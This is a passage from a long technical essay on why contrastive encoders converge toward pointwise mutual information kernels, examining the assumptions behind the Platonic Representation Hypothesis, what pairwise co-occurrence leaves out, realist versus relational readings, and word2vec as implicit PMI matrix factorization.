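Real encoders also have a limited number of dimensions. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, point out that a table of dot products between d-dimensional vectors, plus a constant, has a rank of at most d + 1. The rank is the number of linearly independent rows in the table. If the PMI table of N items has full rank, an exact fit needs about N dimensions, which they call infeasible in practice.

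How much this matters depends on the eigenvalues the encoder has to leave out. Two dimensions are nearly enough for the original seasons, because dropping the third coordinate discards only the eigenvalue of 0.04 and changes each dot product by 0.01. The seasons again form a square, with dot products of 0.94, 0 and −0.94.

Li and colleagues prove a general version for two encoders. They split the PMI into a series of patterns, each with a strength called a singular value, and show that the first D patterns give the best D-dimensional fit in squared error. The extra contrastive loss of the best D-dimensional encoders is at most a constant times the sum of the squares of the remaining singular values. They assume that the PMI is continuous and that the co-occurrence ratio has an upper limit. Making the bound 100 times smaller takes ten times as many dimensions if the squared singular values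 fall as 1/i³, and 10,000 times as many if they fall as 1/i^1.5.

The PMI can have a low rank even when there are many items. Li and colleagues analyse data in which each image belongs to one of K hidden classes, the image determines its class, and the image and its caption are independent given the class. The PMI then has a rank of at most K, however many images there are. They suggest that this kind of structure, together with smooth PMI functions, explains why 512 or 1,024 dimensions work well in practice. The explanation fits less easily with the bijective world of Huh and colleagues, where each event has its own observation, so a low rank has to come from regularities in how events occur together.

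Uesaka and colleagues tried to remove the limit by representing each input as a set of weighted vectors and comparing two sets with a nonlinear function. In principle, this can approximate any PMI that meets their regularity conditions, without adding dimensions as the number of items grows. They trained such models on 3 million and 12 million captioned images, then fitted linear classifiers to the image features. On the smaller dataset, the better of two nonlinear functions gave an average accuracy of 69.01 per cent over 13 benchmarks, compared with 67.00 for ordinary CLIP. On the larger dataset, the averages were 79.08 and 77.89.

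Only part of that gain can come from a closer fit to the PMI. One version kept the weighted sets but compared them with a plain dot product, which restores the limit on rank. On the smaller dataset, it reached 67.40 per cent, against 68.23 for the corresponding nonlinear version. When the models classified images from text prompts without further training, the plain version was slightly ahead, at 27.25 per cent against 27.04.

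### Vectors of equal length

Many contrastive learners, including SimCLR, rescale every vector to length 1. The dot product of any vector with itself is then 1, and dividing by the temperature τ gives every input the same score with itself, 1/τ. An exact fit would therefore require every event to have the same PMI with itself, log [P(a | a) / P(a)]. If P(a | a) is 1/2 for two events with probabilities 0.01 and 0.1, these PMIs are 3.91 and 1.61. Adding a constant to every score can't remove the difference of 2.30.

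The seasons avoid this problem because they are equally common and recur equally often. The temperature then determines the constant, since 1/τ must equal 0.73 + C. At τ = 0.1 the constant is 9.27, and the dot product is 1 for a season with itself, 0.90 for neighbouring seasons and 0.81 for opposite seasons.

*A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) raises a related objection. A dot product of unit vectors lies between −1 and 1, while the PMI ranges from minus infinity for pairs that never occur together to perhaps 5 or 10 for positive pairs. Because the bounded similarity works better in practice than an unbounded dot product, the paper concludes that good representations do not require learning the PMI. A low temperature answers part of this objection, since the scores span 20 units at τ = 0.1, but it does not make every event's PMI with itself equal. The success of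 unit vectors is evidence that useful features do not require an exact PMI kernel, but it does not settle whether different networks end up with similar kernels.

With two encoders, requiring vectors to have equal lengths is only a small restriction. Li and colleagues show that unit vectors with D + 2 dimensions can reproduce the scores of the best D patterns. Each encoder can use one of the two extra dimensions to bring its vectors up to a common length. The other encoder sets that coordinate to zero, so it doesn't affect the dot products between the two encoders' vectors. A shared encoder can't do this because any coordinate it adds enters the dot products between its own vectors.

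If the loss ignored pairs of identical items, neither the negative eigenvalues nor the unequal self-similarities would matter for a shared encoder. For example, adding 0.19 to each diagonal entry of the blurred seasons' kernel makes the alternating eigenvalue positive, and adding a constant to every entry can then correct the remaining negative eigenvalue. In any finite world, setting all diagonal entries to the same large enough value makes the kernel positive semi-definite without changing any similarity between different events, though the encoder may need as many dimensions as there are events. In a large image collection, the same picture seldom appears twice in a pair, so the diagonal may have little influence on training. It has more influence in the idealized world, because the co-occurrence window includes each event paired with itself.

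Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, describe a world in which unit vectors are exactly right. Each event is a point z on a sphere of radius 1, and all points are equally likely. Given z, the density of its partner z′ is proportional to e^(κ z·z′), so partners cluster around z, more tightly for larger κ. This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the bell curve on a sphere. Dividing by the uniform density changes only the constant factor, so

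PMI(z, z′) = κ z·z′ + constant.

The PMI is a dot product of equal-length vectors plus a constant. The vectors need only as many dimensions as the space containing the sphere, even though there are infinitely many events. Nearby points occur together more often than chance, so this smooth world does not meet the assumptions behind the condition that Huh and colleagues prove. Zimmermann and colleagues show that an encoder that minimizes InfoNCE with unlimited negatives recovers the points, up to rotation, reflection and scale, if each event produces a distinct observation and the temperature and vector length match κ.

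They tested the theorem on ten-dimensional points, which a random invertible network turned into observations. A linear regression from the learned vectors to the true points explained 99.4 per cent of the variance, compared with 67 per cent for the raw observations. The figure stayed above 99 per cent when the partners followed a different distribution from the one the theorem assumes, or when the points were not uniform. It fell sharply once the points were more concentrated than the partners around each point, because positive pairs then looked like negative ones. The regression can fit well even if the learned space is stretched in some directions, which would change its dot products. The results therefore show that the underlying points can be recovered when some assumptions fail, but not that the kernel still equals the PMI.

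## How the argument passes from observations to events

The derivations so far treat one medium at a time. Even with exact encoders, a learner trained on photographs and one trained on words converge only if the two media have the same PMI kernel. Huh and colleagues derive this equality by assuming that observation is bijective.

### One dataset under two sets of names

Let x_a be the photograph of event a. Under bijective observation, the photograph at time t is x_a exactly when the event at time t is a. The two statements have the same probability, and so do the matching statements about pairs of times. Adding these up over the window gives

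P(x_a, x_b) = P(a, b) and P(x_a) = P(a).

It follows that PMI(x_a, x_b) = PMI(a, b). The same proof works for the words y_a and y_b. Exact encoders f for photographs and g for words therefore satisfy

f(x_a) · f(x_b) − C_f = PMI(a, b) = g(y_a) · g(y_b) − C_g.

This proof does not depend on what the observations look like. Replacing every photograph with a random serial number would not change the optimal kernel, and two photographs that differ in one pixel would get very different vectors if their events tended to occur alongside different events.

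The assumption of bijective observation already contains much of the conclusion. It makes the photographs and the words a single dataset with two sets of labels, so any learner whose optimum depends only on co-occurrence must reach the same optimum on both. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, use the same step in a theorem about a different family of learners, and remark that such an observation function "only changes coordinates". The substantive mathematics is in the earlier steps, which show that the optimum depends on co-occurrence alone and takes the form of PMI. Whether real photographs and real texts come close to being one dataset is an empirical question.

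The argument depends even more on the premise if an event is only an index of observations. Huh and colleagues suggest that this interpretation may be closer to Plato's intent, and that "the joint distribution of observation indices is itself the platonic reality". An event is then something like a row number in a table with one column of images and one of captions. The argument has to assume that the two columns share their statistics, because this interpretation includes no world outside the table that could explain the match.

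The shared data must also contain positive pairs of different events. If every positive pair joined two observations of the same season, each season would have a PMI of 1.39 with itself and minus infinity with the other three. Photographs and words would still agree on which season is which, but the PMI would no longer place the seasons in a ring. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, raises this problem against Balestriero and LeCun. Their joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) give the two members of a pair similar vectors, while a second term in the loss keeps the vectors spread out. If both members always come from the same event, every suitably spread-out encoding of the events is optimal, so with enough events, two perfectly trained encoders can be entirely unrelated. Balestriero and LeCun's theorem allows pairs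 of different events, so the objection applies only where the pairs are two observations of one state, as the paper's introduction describes them.

Teh, Koyama and Dubrawski (2026), in *Separability Is Not Alignability*, encountered the problem in chemistry. They trained an encoder on mass spectra, which record the fragments of a molecule, to predict one spectrum of a molecule from others of the same molecule. They prove that a loss of this kind does not determine how different molecules are arranged. Their encoder separated molecules better than DreaMS, an existing spectrum encoder (0.49 against at most 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1), but its mutual nearest-neighbour score with an encoder of molecular structures was only 0.03, compared with 0.09 for DreaMS. DreaMS had also trained on millions more spectra, so the loss may not explain the whole difference.

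### When several events share an observation

Suppose a language has one word for both autumn and winter. The word occurs with "spring" whenever either season does, so the joint probability is 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07. If the two words occurred independently, it would be 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125, so their PMI is log(0.07/0.125) = log 0.56, or −0.58. In the photographs, spring has a PMI of −0.22 with winter and −1.14 with autumn, so no single entry in the text kernel can match both.

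"Summer" also has a PMI of −0.58 with the merged word, so nothing in the text shows that spring borders winter and summer borders autumn. The mutual information between the members of a positive pair falls from 0.20 to 0.14.

A general formula covers this case and others in which an observation leaves its event uncertain. If each observation depends only on its own event, then

P(x, x′) / (P(x) P(x′)) = Σ P(a | x) P(b | x′) × P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)),

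where the sum runs over all events a and b. The ratio for two observations is an average of the ratios for the events they could stand for. For the merged word it is the average of 0.80 and 0.32, which is 0.56. Anyone who knows the event kernel and these probabilities can calculate the text kernel, but the reverse calculation is impossible because different event kernels can have the same averages. In the extreme case of one word for everything, every PMI is zero.

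Language and images can both lose information. Huh and colleagues doubt that language can convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, or that an image can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Mass spectra also lose information, since some molecules with the same atoms arranged differently have nearly identical spectra.

### When one event has several observations

The opposite departure from bijection can be harmless. Let each photograph depend on its event and on a nuisance, such as the camera angle, and suppose that the photograph still identifies its event. If the nuisances of the two photographs in a pair are independent once the events are given, then

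P(x, x′) = P(a, b) P(x | a) P(x′ | b),

while P(x) = P(a) P(x | a) and P(x′) = P(b) P(x′ | b). The factors P(x | a) and P(x′ | b) cancel, so the PMI of the photographs equals the PMI of the events. If 70 per cent of winter photographs show snow, a snowy winter photograph occurs with a spring photograph 0.035 of the time, chance predicts 0.04375, and the ratio is 0.80 as before. Huh and colleagues state that their argument fails for stochastic observation functions, but randomness alone does not break it.

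An exact encoder would have to ignore the nuisance completely. The squared distance between two of its vectors is the sum of their self-similarities minus twice their similarity, and this distance is zero for two photographs of one event. Teh and colleagues similarly prove that if a spectrum encoder with unit vectors had exactly the same kernel as a molecule encoder, all the spectra of a molecule would have the same vector. In the encoders they measured, the mean squared distance between spectra of the same molecule was 0.14 to 0.51, compared with 4 for opposite vectors.

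Having many observations per event also complicates measurement. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) used sets with 11 generated captions for each image, or 12 generated images for each text prompt, and added the extra items to one medium at a time. This lowered the mutual nearest-neighbour score, even when any caption of the right image counted as a match. An image's nearest neighbour was now often another image with the same caption, while the nearest neighbour in the text encoder still had to be a different caption. A version of the score that merged such duplicates and adjusted the size of the neighbourhood stayed stable. Koepke and colleagues therefore attribute the fall to the score rather than to disagreement between the encoders.

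Errors do more damage than harmless variety because the observation no longer identifies the event. Suppose a writer names a random season 20 per cent of the time, independently for each member of a pair. The PMIs for identical, neighbouring and opposite words change from 0.73, −0.22 and −1.14 to 0.53, −0.14 and −0.57. Their order stays the same, but the gap between identical and neighbouring words shrinks by 31 per cent and the gap between neighbours and opposites by 53 per cent, so no single scale and offset can restore the original kernel. In *On the Properties and Estimation of Pointwise Mutual Information Profiles*, Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023) prove that replacing a share α of one variable's values with unrelated noise leaves at most 1 − α of the mutual information. Here the noise affects both words, so the original mutual information of 0.20 can fall to no more than 0.8 ×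 0.8 × 0.20, or 0.13, and the actual value is 0.08.

### When a pair shares its nuisance

The cancellation fails if the two members of a positive pair tend to have the same nuisance. Write n and n′ for their nuisances. If the nuisances are independent of the events, the probabilities multiply and the logarithms add:

PMI(x, x′) = PMI(a, b) + PMI(n, n′).

Suppose two cameras take equal numbers of photographs, one with a warm tint and the other with a cool tint. If both photographs come from the same camera in 90 per cent of positive pairs, matching tints have a PMI of log 1.8, or 0.59, and different tints have a PMI of log 0.2, or −1.61. A winter and a summer photograph from the same camera then score −1.14 + 0.59 = −0.55, while two winter photographs from different cameras score 0.73 − 1.61 = −0.88. The ideal critic therefore rates a winter photograph as closer to a summer photograph from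 the same camera than to a winter photograph from the other camera, but a text encoder has no tint to match.

Shared nuisance is normal in practice. The image encoder DINOv2 trains on crops of a single photograph, which share lighting and viewpoint, and two masked copies of a sentence have the same wording. Even the definition of co-occurrence introduces some, because the window pairs each moment with itself, and the two observations are then identical.

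An encoder with few dimensions may leave out a weak nuisance. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, for the learners they study, the encoder uses coordinates for nuisance only when the members of a pair correlate more strongly on it than on the weakest event pattern the encoder has room for. In the two-camera example, the members of a pair have a correlation of 0.8 on tint and of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.20 on the three season patterns. An encoder with three coordinates would use one for tint and drop the season pattern with a correlation of 0.20.

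### When the media sample the world differently

Bijection guarantees the same kernel only if both media record the same sequence of events. Suppose photographers record all seasons equally but writers favour winter, so that a pair of texts is twice as likely to enter the data if one member is about winter and four times as likely if both are. Every season still has exactly one word. Spring has a PMI of −0.22 with both winter and summer in the photographs, but −0.34 with winter and 0.01 with summer in the texts, so spring is closer to summer than to winter only in the texts.

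This kind of distortion has a simple form. If the weight of a pair is the product of one weight for each event, the new kernel is

PMI(a, b) − u(a) − u(b) + constant,

where u(a) depends only on how strongly the medium favours the events that occur near a. These terms cancel when the squared distance between two vectors is calculated from their dot products. Exact encoders for the two media would therefore arrange the events in the same shape, but at a different position relative to the origin. Centred kernel alignment, which subtracts the averages of rows and columns, would give them a perfect score. A comparison of nearest neighbours by dot product might not.

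The form is lost when the weight depends on the combination. For example, if writers often contrasted summer with winter, those two words would become more similar but their neighbours would not, which would change the shape.

Positives and negatives can also come from different sources within one medium or pair of media. Teh and colleagues matched spectra with molecules, taking positives from a library of measured compounds and negatives from a much wider chemical database. The ideal score is then the PMI plus the log ratio of a molecule's frequencies in the two sources. To check whether the models had learned this extra term, they ranked candidate molecules by their average score over the training spectra, without using the spectrum being matched. The mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the correct molecule's rank) of this blind ranking was 0.12 to 0.14 above chance, at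 least half of the full models' gain. When the negatives came from the same library as the positives, the blind ranking did no better than chance.

### When "together" means different things

Huh and colleagues define co-occurrence with the same kind of window in every medium, and the proof holds only if the windows select the same pairs of moments. In practice, one learner may pair crops of a photograph while another pairs words a few places apart. There is no available way to convert between the two.

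A wider window weakens associations and also changes their relative sizes. Suppose half of the positive pairs in the text come from moments so far apart that their seasons are unrelated. The PMI becomes 0.43 for a season with itself, −0.11 with a neighbour and −0.42 with its opposite. The gap between the first two values shrinks from 0.96 to 0.54, while the gap between the last two shrinks more, from 0.92 to 0.31.

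Widening the window can reverse the order. In the alternating world of day and night, a window of one step made day more like night than like itself. A window of two steps gives day a PMI of 0.18 with itself and −0.22 with night. Two learners with these windows would get opposite results for whether day is more like itself or night, even with perfect records of the same events.

Small mismatches may matter less for other learners. Balestriero and LeCun prove a bound on the distance between two of their encodings when the events are equally frequent in both media. After the best rotation, this distance is at most proportional to the difference between the pair distributions, divided by a gap in the strengths of the patterns. In the text with half its pairs unrelated, the unrelated pairs weaken the patterns of the seasons without changing them. Balestriero and LeCun's learners would be unaffected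 as long as the encoder kept whole patterns, because the loss gives every coordinate the same variance. The PMI kernel retains the strengths, so it is more sensitive to the window.

### Continuous observations

The assumption of discreteness is easier to relax. Any exact value of a continuous quantity such as temperature has probability zero, so the PMI uses densities instead of probabilities. Densities depend on the units, but this doesn't affect the PMI. Changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies the density of each temperature by 5/9, which multiplies the product of two such densities by 25/81. The joint density of the two temperatures is also multiplied by 25/81, so the ratio of the joint density to the product stays the same.

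Czyż and colleagues prove the same for any smooth invertible change of coordinates, where the stretching factor varies from place to place but still cancels. That proof does not cover a photograph with a million pixels and an event with a few dimensions, because the two have no densities in the same space. Their more general theorem compares the distribution of pairs directly with the distribution of independent draws, and it requires only that some function recovers the event from the observation.

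Both versions require that any combination with positive probability among positive pairs also has positive probability among independent draws. In a continuous world, pairing each moment with itself breaks this condition. A fixed share of positive pairs would be exact matches, which independent draws almost never produce, so the ratio for those pairs would be infinite. The window would have to exclude pairings of a moment with itself.

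### The proposed cap

Huh and colleagues concede that their argument "only strictly holds for bijective projections" of the events. For other cases, they propose that representations become the same when the inputs contain enough information and the models have enough capacity. Otherwise, agreement is limited by the mutual information between the input signals and by each model's capacity. They offer this as a starting point, without a proof or a formula relating the amount of information to the degree of agreement.

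Such a formula would need more than the mutual information, which might set an upper limit on agreement but cannot predict how close two learners come to it. In the seasons example, a language with one word for "autumn or winter" loses as much information as a language with one word for "winter or summer". The mutual information between photograph and word is 1.04 nats in both, against 1.39 for a full vocabulary. But if each season takes the PMIs of its word, the centred kernel alignment between text and photographs is 0.79 for the first language and 0.69 for the second, so merging opposite seasons reduces agreement more than merging neighbouring ones. Agreement can also fall short when no information is missing, as in the examples with different rates and windows, where each photograph still determines its word.

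Huh and colleagues leave open whether the cap matters in practice. They point out that CLIP learns only what images and captions share and still does well on purely visual tasks. This is evidence that the shared information is useful, but not that separately trained encoders have the same kernel. Koepke and colleagues argue that missing information explains only part of the gap, because longer captions stopped improving agreement at 100 to 250 words, when it was still well below the agreement between two models of the same medium. But a language model wrote their captions, and the extra words may have added little new information about the image.

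| Assumption | What fails without it | Does a weaker assumption suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Each observation belongs to one event | Ratios are averaged over the events that an observation could stand for | No, not for the full event kernel |
| Each event has one observation | An event has many observations, which may carry nuisance into the kernel | Yes: each observation identifies its event, and nuisances within a pair are independent given the events |
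| Positive pairs share no nuisance | The PMI of the nuisance adds to that of the events | Not for an exact match, though a small encoder may omit weak nuisance |
| Both media record events at the same rates | Each PMI shifts by an amount for each of its two events | Yes for distances between vectors, if a pair's weight is a product of one weight per event; no for dot products |
| Both media use the same window | Gaps between PMIs change unequally, and their order can reverse | Not in general; for some other learners, a small mismatch causes a limited error |
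| Some positive pairs join different events | The kernel only distinguishes identical events from different ones | No |
| Events and observations are discrete | Single values have probability zero | Yes: density ratios, if the event is recoverable and exact self-pairs are left out |

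## What co-occurrence in pairs leaves out about the world

Suppose every assumption in the derivation holds, so that a network reaches the PMI kernel of the events exactly. Huh and colleagues introduce this result as convergence to "a representation of P(Z)", where P(Z) is the joint distribution over whole sequences of events, but they conclude only that the kernel represents "certain pairwise statistics" of that distribution. The difference matters because two worlds can have the same pairwise statistics and still behave very differently.

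### The direction of time

In a simple example, the world has three states, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability one half and otherwise moves to the next state in the cycle A, B, C, A. With a window of one step, the co-occurrence distribution pairs each moment equally often with itself, the next moment and the previous one. A is therefore paired with A two thirds of the time, and with B and C one sixth of the time each. Since every state has probability one third, the PMI is log 2 (about 0.69) for a state with itself and −log 2 for two different states.

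Running the cycle backwards, from A to C to B, gives the same kernel. This is true of any sequence, because reversal changes the order of two moments but not the distance between them, and the window counts both orders. A film of an egg breaking has the same PMI kernel as the film played backwards.

The kernel doesn't even show whether there is a direction. In another world, each state stays the same with probability one half and changes to either of the others with probability one quarter. The PMIs are again 0.69 and −0.69, but B and C are equally likely to come directly after A, whereas in the cycle C never does. If the cycle never paused, each state would occur equally often with itself, its successor and its predecessor. Every PMI would then be zero, and an exact encoder would give all three states the same vector, even though the sequence is perfectly regular.

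The kernel shows that the four seasons form a ring, but not whether spring comes before or after winter. Ordered counts, like those of Church and Hanks, would preserve that order.

### Rules that involve three events

The exclusive-or of two binary digits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose a learner trains on many sequences. Each starts with two fair coin flips, and every later term is the exclusive-or of the two before it. The four equally likely sequences are 000000…, 011011…, 101101… and 110110…, so the first two terms determine the rest.

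Any two terms one or two steps apart still behave like independent coin flips. For example, each possible pair of first and third terms (00, 01, 10 and 11) occurs in one of the four sequences. With a window of two steps, the PMI in a long sequence is 0.18 for equal digits and −0.22 for different ones, the same as for real coin flips. Equal digits score higher only because the window pairs each moment with itself.

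A wider window reveals part of the pattern. Every term equals the term three places earlier, so with a window of three steps the PMI of equal digits is 0.36, compared with 0.13 for coin flips. But no window reveals the exclusive-or rule, because a sequence that repeats the results of three coin flips forever has the same joint probabilities for every pair of terms, whatever the distance between them. The first two terms determine the third in the exclusive-or sequences but don't help predict it in the repeated coin flips.

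The same thing can happen across media. Saporta, Puli and colleagues (2024), in *Contrasting with Symile*, set up three media that each supply one digit, with one digit equal to the exclusive-or of the other two. They trained encoders with the CLIP loss on each pair of media and then predicted one digit from the other two. The accuracy was 0.5, which is chance. Their alternative scores three vectors at once, by multiplying matching entries of all three and adding up the products. The best score for a triple is

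log [ P(a, b, c) / (P(a) P(b) P(c)) ]

plus a constant, which extends the PMI from two items to three. For the exclusive-or, this logarithm is 0.69 for the four possible combinations and minus infinity for the four impossible ones.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Pairs Miss for Higher-Order Multimodal Alignment*, measure what pairs leave out with connected information, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the most random distribution with the same pair probabilities. For three exclusive-or digits, that most random distribution is three independent coin flips, and the connected information is log 2, which is all of the dependence among the digits. In their less artificial example, French speech and a caption containing "pomme" and "Fisch" together point to a picture of an apple. A picture of a fish would fit either the caption or the speech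 alone, but not both together.

It is harder to establish how much this matters in ordinary data. Zhang and colleagues tested retrieval of an item in one medium from the other two, using four datasets on emotion and humour. Compared with pairwise training, their own method, which adds a three-way term, raised the share of queries with the correct item in the top ten from 23.1 to 23.7 per cent, 8.9 to 9.4, 12.6 to 14.5 and 59.0 to 64.4. The method of Saporta and colleagues did worse than pairwise training on all four datasets.

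The small gains suggest that pairs carry most of the usable information in these datasets, but the gains may also be small because the remaining information is hard to learn. Zhang and colleagues prove that a three-way term receives little training signal when a pairwise check already rejects the negatives. They built a test in which only one training sample in ten needs all three media. On those samples, pairwise training reached 48.6 per cent accuracy and the best earlier three-way method reached 68.4 per cent. Training the three-way term on negatives that pass the pairwise check raised accuracy to 89.6 per cent. A learner may therefore rely mostly on pairs even when its critic can express more.

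### When pairs are enough

In some worlds, pairs leave nothing out. If the current event contains everything about the past that affects the future, and the rules stay the same over time, the probabilities of successive pairs determine the probabilities of whole sequences. The kernel loses the order within each pair, but that order carries no information if the process looks the same forwards and backwards.

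Suppose the world of seasons is like this and the window is one step. Winter is paired with winter 52 per cent of the time, but a third of all pairings join a moment to itself. Once those are excluded, the season after winter is winter 28 per cent of the time, spring 30, autumn 30 and summer 12. Someone who had only this world's kernel and knew the width of the window could forecast it as well as anyone.

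What pairs leave out therefore depends on how much an event contains, and bijective observation limits what an event can contain. A photograph of a pendulum at the bottom of its swing does not show which way the pendulum is moving. If each photograph belongs to exactly one event, the event can't include the direction of movement either, and predicting the next photograph takes at least two earlier ones. An event that covered a short stretch of time could include the direction, but then every observation would have to be a clip instead of a photograph.

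These limits apply to the contrastive endpoint and not to every network, since language models predict from many earlier words at once.

### The realist reading

Huh and colleagues link their hypothesis to convergent realism, the philosophical view that science is converging on the truth. They write that in the idealized world, knowing P(Z) would amount to "a world model over the events that cause our observations". Knowing the PMI kernel does not generally amount to knowing P(Z). With a two-step window, for example, the exclusive-or sequences have the same kernel as coin flips, even though their distributions differ.

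Huh and colleagues also allow a weaker form of realism, in which an event is only an index of observations. They cite scholars who argue that Plato's allegory rejects any notion of a true state of the world. Treating events as indices removes the commitment to a world behind the observations, but pairwise statistics still leave out part of the joint distribution of those indices.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, object that representations could not converge on P(Z), because P(Z) generates the events and does not represent them. They reconstruct the claim by treating the shared PMI kernel as "knowledge of P(Z)". The three-state cycle and the exclusive-or show that even this reconstruction overstates what the kernel captures about P(Z).

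Ramidi and Scharp also separate claims that discussions of the hypothesis often treat as one. Representations might share a structure without becoming more alike over time. A shared structure might be inaccurate, and even an accurate one might not describe anything fundamental about reality. They accept that representations share a structure but reject the claim that it describes fundamental reality. They point out that the word "dragon" has similar neighbours in English and Portuguese, such as words for serpents and monsters, although there are no dragons to observe. They also argue that some of our descriptions reflect the observer, since lukewarm water feels hot to a cold hand and cold to a warm one.

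These arguments count against a strong form of realism more than against the PMI claim. If an event is only an index, it can be a mention of a dragon or a drawing of one. But the networks then share a pattern in what people write and draw.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, likewise distinguish a modest reading from a strong one. On the modest reading, networks converge on a statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations, and the nature of that structure stays open. On the strong reading, networks recover the structure of reality. Landau and Keren argue that similar kernels can't support the strong reading because they don't settle what a representation is about. They rely on a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a horse in poor light activates the same internal state as a dog, correlation alone does not determine whether the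 state represents dogs or "dogs and badly lit horses".

Even a perfect kernel can leave such questions open. Moving every season one place round the ring leaves the table of PMIs unchanged, and so does reversing the ring. Someone with only the two kernels would therefore find eight equally good ways to match the four photographs to the four words. Less regular kernels allow fewer matches. Ramidi and Scharp report that Schnaus and colleagues matched image classes to words without any paired examples and classified 51.1 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10 per cent by chance. Such matching can pair the vectors of one network with those of another, but Fodor's question would arise for both networks.

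### The relational reading

*Reality and Practice* (2026) accepts the evidence of convergence and the use of kernels to describe it, but rejects the Platonic interpretation. It argues that the mathematics is purely relational. The endpoint is a co-occurrence statistic of the distribution that generates the data, and the mathematics doesn't require a Platonic ontology. Drawing on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, the paper instead treats categories as useful compressions whose members share a family resemblance. It holds that human practice, under physical constraints, connects images with language, and that the shared geometry is a snapshot of this changing practice.

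The point about the mathematics is correct, since the derivation uses only probabilities and would give the same result for events in a computer game as for a record of the weather. But it assumes that photographs and words share these statistics, and both readings need an explanation of why they do. A realist can answer that both record the same world. On the relational reading, the explanation is practice under physical constraints, which still depends partly on the physical world.

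Ramidi and Scharp propose a similar explanation. Things that occur together in human experience also occur together in what people write, photograph and record. Someone who describes a hiking trip is likely to use the words "mountain", "trail" and "camping" because those things go together on a hike. On this account, networks converge on the statistics of the world as people experience it at human scale. Cameras mostly record the light that human eyes can see, and people choose what to photograph and write about. This is still convergence on something about the world, and the disagreement with a modest realist is over how far the result extends beyond the conditions that produced the data.

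*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers et al., 2026) extends the argument to animals and brains. An *Umwelt* is the part of the world that a particular organism can sense and act on. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet light but not red. Bosch and colleagues argue that two systems have similar representations to the extent that their senses, goals and surroundings overlap. If they are right, some differences between representations are adaptations and should be systematic and useful, whereas if there is a single best representation, differences are errors that should shrink as systems improve. As evidence for adaptation, they cite the varied senses of animals and the finding that most conventionally trained vision networks rely on texture to recognize objects, while people rely more on shape.

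This evidence doesn't contradict the PMI result, which already allows kernels to differ when media lose different information or sample events differently. A bee and a person, for example, do not have bijective views of the same events. A decisive counterexample would be two systems that receive the same information about the same events, with equal frequency, and still develop different representations because their goals differ.

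### What each side would have to show

Since all sides accept the mathematics, high agreement between existing image and text networks doesn't show which side is right. A realist would have to show that data free of human selection, such as continuous recordings from automatic instruments, leads to the same kernel. For "model of reality" to mean more than pairwise statistics, the networks would also have to distinguish worlds that have the same pair probabilities. Landau and Keren would further require researchers to identify which internal states carry content, how those states contribute to success and failure at tasks, and what they cause elsewhere in the network.

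*Reality and Practice* implies that the shared geometry should change when practice changes. Encoders trained on texts from different periods should differ in how they represent things that people came to treat differently, even where the physical world stayed the same. If automatic recordings produced the same kernel as human texts, practice would be a weaker explanation of the match.

The argument about human scale is the hardest to test, because comparing two kernels requires matching inputs. A network trained on particle collisions and one trained on holiday photographs have no inputs in common, so their kernels cannot be compared. A usable test needs different instruments that record the same scenes, such as an ordinary camera and an ultraviolet one. The result would count against a single endpoint only if the two kernels differed by more than could be explained by the information each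 camera misses.

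## Word embeddings as factors of a co-occurrence matrix

Ten years before Huh and colleagues, Levy and Goldberg found PMI at the optimum of a much simpler contrastive learner, word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues had introduced in 2013. Word2vec gives every word in a vocabulary a vector, or list of numbers, and adjusts these vectors until their dot products separate words that occur near each other in text from random pairs. Its encoder is only a lookup table, so it doesn't use a word's spelling to determine its vector. *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) showed that the best dot products are PMIs minus a constant. Since multiplying two small tables of vectors produces the large table of dot products, Levy and Goldberg described word2vec as factorizing a PMI matrix without explicitly constructing it.

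### The shifted PMI matrix

The version they analysed, skip-gram with negative sampling, takes a word w and a context word c from a few places away as a positive pair. For each positive pair it draws k random context words, in proportion to how often they occur, and pairs them with w as negatives. The loss for one positive pair and its negatives is

−log σ(w · c) − Σ log σ(−w · c_j),

where the sum runs over the k negatives. This is the binary NCE loss with k negatives for every positive, so the best score is again the log odds that a pair is positive.

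Let #(w, c) be the number of times the pair occurs in the corpus, #(w) and #(c) the numbers of pairs that contain each word, and D the total number of pairs. Over the whole corpus, the pair turns up #(w, c) times as a positive and about k #(w) #(c) / D times as a negative. The logarithm of the ratio is

w · c = log [ #(w, c) D / (#(w) #(c)) ] − log k = PMI(w, c) − log k.

The shift is zero for k = 1, 1.61 for k = 5 (the number of negatives in the world of seasons) and 2.71 for k = 15.

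Mikolov and colleagues got better results by sampling negative examples in proportion to each word's frequency raised to the 3/4 power. This adds ¼ log P(c) plus a constant to the optimal score, so the added amount is 2.30 higher for a context word 10,000 times as common as another. Levy and Goldberg note that a modified PMI accounts for this change, but they used plain frequencies in their experiments.

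### Two vectors for every word

Each word has a word vector, used when it is the central word, and a context vector, used when it is context. The theorem concerns the dot product of a word vector and a context vector, but people usually discard the context vectors and compare the word vectors with each other. The theorem does not determine the similarities between word vectors. Doubling the first coordinate of every word vector and halving the first coordinate of every context vector would change these similarities but leave all the dot products and the loss unchanged. Levy and Goldberg say they know of no formal proof that word2vec gives similar words similar vectors.

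Allen, Balažević and Hospedales (2018), in *What the Vec?*, explain why the two sets of vectors differ even when a symmetric window makes PMI symmetric. Real PMI matrices usually have negative eigenvalues, which a single set of vectors cannot express. The simplest solution gives a word the same coordinates in both sets, except that the sign changes wherever the eigenvalue is negative. *Context Vectors are Reflections of Word Vectors in Half the Dimensions* (2019) builds a model of text on a similar relation.

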